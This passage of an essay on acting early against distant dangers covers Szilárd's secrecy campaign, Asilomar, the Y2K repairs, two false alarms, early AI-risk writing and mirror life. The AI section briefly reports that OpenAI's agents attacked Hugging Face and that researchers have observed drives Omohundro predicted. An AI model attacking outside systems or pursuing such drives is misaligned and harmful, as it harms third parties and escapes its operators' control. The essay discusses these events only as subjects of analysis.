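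Leading British physicists disliked Szilárd's plan. They thought secrecy was bad for science, and some suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study by Katja Grace, concludes that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military in it. It is unclear which of these Szilárd intended.

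Leo Szilard tried again to limit publication after the discovery of fission. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

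Fermi and Szilárd had the same result and had asked an American journal to hold their papers back. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd answered that nobody had yet published the *number* of neutrons, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he expected Joliot to give in eventually, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs.

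On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a better plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing them, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

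Joliot refused. He believed in open science, feared that others would publish first, and thought a bomb was many years away. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced his result. Weart adds that the proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. Later in April Joliot wrote to Szilárd that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if every laboratory able to study the question joined.

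On 22 April his team published its estimate of the number of neutrons. Within weeks, physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, with Europe at war. Fermi measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish, but the head of his department persuaded him to keep the figure secret. German physicists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them, an arrangement in which the government took no part.

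Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons.

So Szilárd's earliest work, which makes him the best example in the survey, protected nobody directly. The secrecy that may have helped came six years later, when the danger was plain to most of the people involved. But the early work was not entirely wasted. Breit took up the cause after long conversations with Szilárd and his friend Eugene Wigner, and the plan Breit used grew out of ideas Szilárd had been improving since 1935.

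### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists had more success in persuading each other to stop. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to other DNA in 1972. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. A year later, a new method made it easy to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked biologists to stop some of these experiments voluntarily, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

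The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, and it ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Biologists relaxed the rules over the years as they learned that the research was much safer than they had feared.

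Asilomar is a good example of acting before any harm occurred, but not of acting decades ahead, because its organisers were dealing with experiments that laboratories could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years off.

It is also unclear whether the rules would have worked. Biologists developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than they expected. Grace gives an example of why the size of the danger matters. Suppose a germ escapes once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures halve the harm if the germ causes stomach aches, but if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

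Part of the biologists' advantage over Szilárd was their standing. The 1974 request came from some of the best-known people in molecular biology, while Szilárd had no job and no government backing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six comparable cases of scientists or companies restraining themselves, including these two. Such efforts were more likely when the field was small, respected scientists and journals supported them, and the government seemed ready to step in. The biologists behind the 1974 request also worried that Congress would write the rules if they did not.

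### The Year 2000 repairs

The Year 2000 problem had a known arrival date. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so in 2000 a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. The programmer Bob Bemer pointed out the danger in the 1970s, but most organisations did not start repairs until the 1990s. The repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. On 1 January 2000 there were only scattered failures.

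Waiting until the 1990s to fix the Y2K bug was mostly sensible. Everybody knew the deadline, the repair was simple though tedious, and companies would replace many of the old programs anyway. Engineers could also set the clock forward on a copy of a system and see what broke.

The year 2000 computer faults were real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had fixed got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave about 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Many people nevertheless concluded from the quiet New Year that the problem had been a hoax. Their best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent much less and also had few serious failures. But those countries relied less on computers, and much of their software came from foreign suppliers who had already repaired it. The comparison suggests that some of the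 money was wasted, perhaps a lot of it, but not that the repairs were pointless.

### Why success leaves so little evidence

If a disaster does not happen, either the preparation worked or there was nothing to prevent. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and that a protection would stop it in 80% of cases. There is then a 24% chance that the danger is real and the protection stops it, and a 70% chance that the danger is not real. If the year passes without a disaster, the chance that the protection prevented one is therefore 24/94, or about 26%.

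The experts have learned almost nothing, since 26% is close to the 30% they started with. The more reliable a protection is, the less people can learn about the danger when no harm occurs. If this protection had been certain to work, the experts would have learned nothing.

Judging whether the preparation was worthwhile takes other evidence. For recombinant DNA, later experiments showed that the organisms were mostly harmless. For the Year 2000 problem, the evidence came from tests and from the systems that engineers missed, and for Szilárd, it came from German papers captured after the war. People who want to know whether their preparations are worthwhile should therefore decide beforehand what to measure and, if possible, compare themselves with somebody who is not preparing.

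Because of this difficulty, people may not credit good preparation or criticize bad preparation. Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning prevented it.

### Two false alarms

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have several hundred of these missiles within a few years. A panel advising President Eisenhower proposed about $44 billion of extra defence spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters, but Eisenhower rejected most of the plan. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and early in 1961 his government sped up its own missile programmes. That September, American intelligence used satellite photographs to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the true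 number was probably four.

The United States later deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. Nobody can say how many were due to the false alarm, since the country would have built a large force anyway. The build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, and many historians think Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up. If so, the false alarm contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

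In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed millions, a small fraction of his forecast. Ehrlich also wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many under threat of losing pay, housing or food rations. The programme was older than the book, and foreign lenders and aid agencies had encouraged it for years, so Ehrlich bears only a small part of the blame. But the wider alarm about overpopulation helped make coercion seem acceptable.

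The first false alarm cost money and raised the risk of war, but a government can cancel an order for missiles when a forecast turns out to be wrong. The second injured people who had no say in it, and most of those operations were permanent.

AI Impacts doubts that either case is good evidence about very early action. In the missile gap, people were responding to a danger they thought already existed, and Ehrlich was writing about a danger only five to ten years away. The two cases do show that regulators' record of few clear false alarms is a poor guide to threats that frighten governments or the public.

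The work that did the most to prevent famine began long before Ehrlich's warning. From 1944, the plant scientist Norman Borlaug bred wheat in Mexico that resisted disease and yielded far more grain. India bought the seed in bulk in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Borlaug was trying to help Mexican farmers, not responding to a forecast of famine in India. His research is one of the best examples of early work that proved useful later, and it would have been worth doing even if no famine had ever threatened.

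### Were the early writers on AI risk right?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) asked how well writers before 2015 had foreseen such events. He gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, four documents: an essay Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation in which Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Amodei took part. By his summary of Claude's verdicts, Yudkowsky's essay and Bostrom's book were mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about the kind of technology involved. Claude called Yudkowsky both "the most wrong and the most prescient" person in the 2013 conversation. Researchers have now observed some of the drives Omohundro expected, although in systems unlike those he imagined.

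This is weak evidence. Muehlhauser says he has not checked the assessments. Claude knew how events had turned out, which makes a vague prediction look better than it was. Amodei, who took part in the conversation, runs the company that makes Claude. Muehlhauser also chose documents by people who were worried. A fairer test would mix those documents with writing by sceptics from the same years, hide the names, and ask several human readers to score specific claims.

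Even if the verdict is right, it covers only prediction. Szilárd predicted the bomb correctly in 1934, but his patent protected nobody. Someone who foresees a danger but misjudges the technology can persuade people to take the danger seriously, but will probably design the wrong safeguards. A commenter on the EA Forum post *the ai people have been right a lot* objects that there is no clear evidence that the AI safety movement has changed the course of AI for the better.

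In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj asks whether the early warnings did harm. Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger models faster than some colleagues wanted, then left to found a safety-minded company that also builds the most advanced models. Henryaj compares him to Szilárd, who first tried to hide the chain reaction and later urged the American government to study it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because according to MIRI the committee that Szilárd's appeal led to does not seem to have caused the later rush to build the bomb. AI companies founded by people worried about AI have clearly had more effect on the pace of development than Szilárd's committee seems to have had.

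Early concern about advanced AI helped build the field that METR drew on to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation relied little on early theories about how advanced AI would work.

### Mirror life

People are now trying to prepare for *mirror life* without a warning. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one, and the first would most likely be a bacterium.

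Biologists once thought a mirror organism would be unusually safe. *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, suggested that it could live apart from natural life without affecting it, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers $3 million to work towards mirror cells.

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including Church and recipients of that grant, warned in the journal *Science* that the opposite might be true. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group asked scientists not to create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. Asimov Press' *The Dangers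 of Mirrored Life* reports that several members of the group had previously hoped to make a mirror organism.

The warning came early, when the group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. At a symposium in Tokyo in September 2025, one of the organisers of the international discussions estimated it was 10 to 30 years away (*Mirror life at the crossroads*).

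Waiting for a clearer sign of mirror life would be risky. A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that there are few reliable early signs and that the first successful experiment might make control impossible. If so, the threat would arrive in a laboratory before anyone fell ill, and a government that waited for the organism to appear would have no warning. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, adds that neither secure laboratories nor medical countermeasures can currently reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

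The main objection is that the danger is deduced from biology and nobody has tested it. Asimov Press notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the group's 300-page technical report. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and British government advisers pointed out that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but they do not make a release safe enough to try.

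Another objection is that restraint could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, so they could be used to make longer-lasting drugs. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the debate for concentrating on the dangers. In June 2026, Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of whole mirror organisms currently far outweigh their benefits.

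The difficult part is deciding where to stop the research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce mirror drugs cheaply but would also be a long step towards a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project begun in 2025, says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. Restricting it too early would deprive patients of useful drugs, but waiting too long would leave a determined laboratory only a few steps from a mirror cell.

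Scientists have moved faster than governments. Members of the original group set up a fund to organise international discussions, and others have proposed a test that could detect mirror organisms by the light they give off (*Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*). In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. But in July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out any policy. *Дзеркальне життя* (РБК-Україна) has since reported that US government documents mention mirror organisms, which may or may not lead to restrictions.

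The effort to prevent mirror life has several advantages that Szilárd lacked. The field is small, its leading researchers called for the restraint themselves, and most of the benefits don't require making the dangerous organism. Some of these researchers have already changed what they work on as a result. It will be much harder to show that the restraint prevented anything, because if no mirror bacterium exists in 2050, making one may simply have been too difficult. As Szilárd found with Joliot, restraint also depends on every capable laboratory holding back, and nobody can say how long they will have to.
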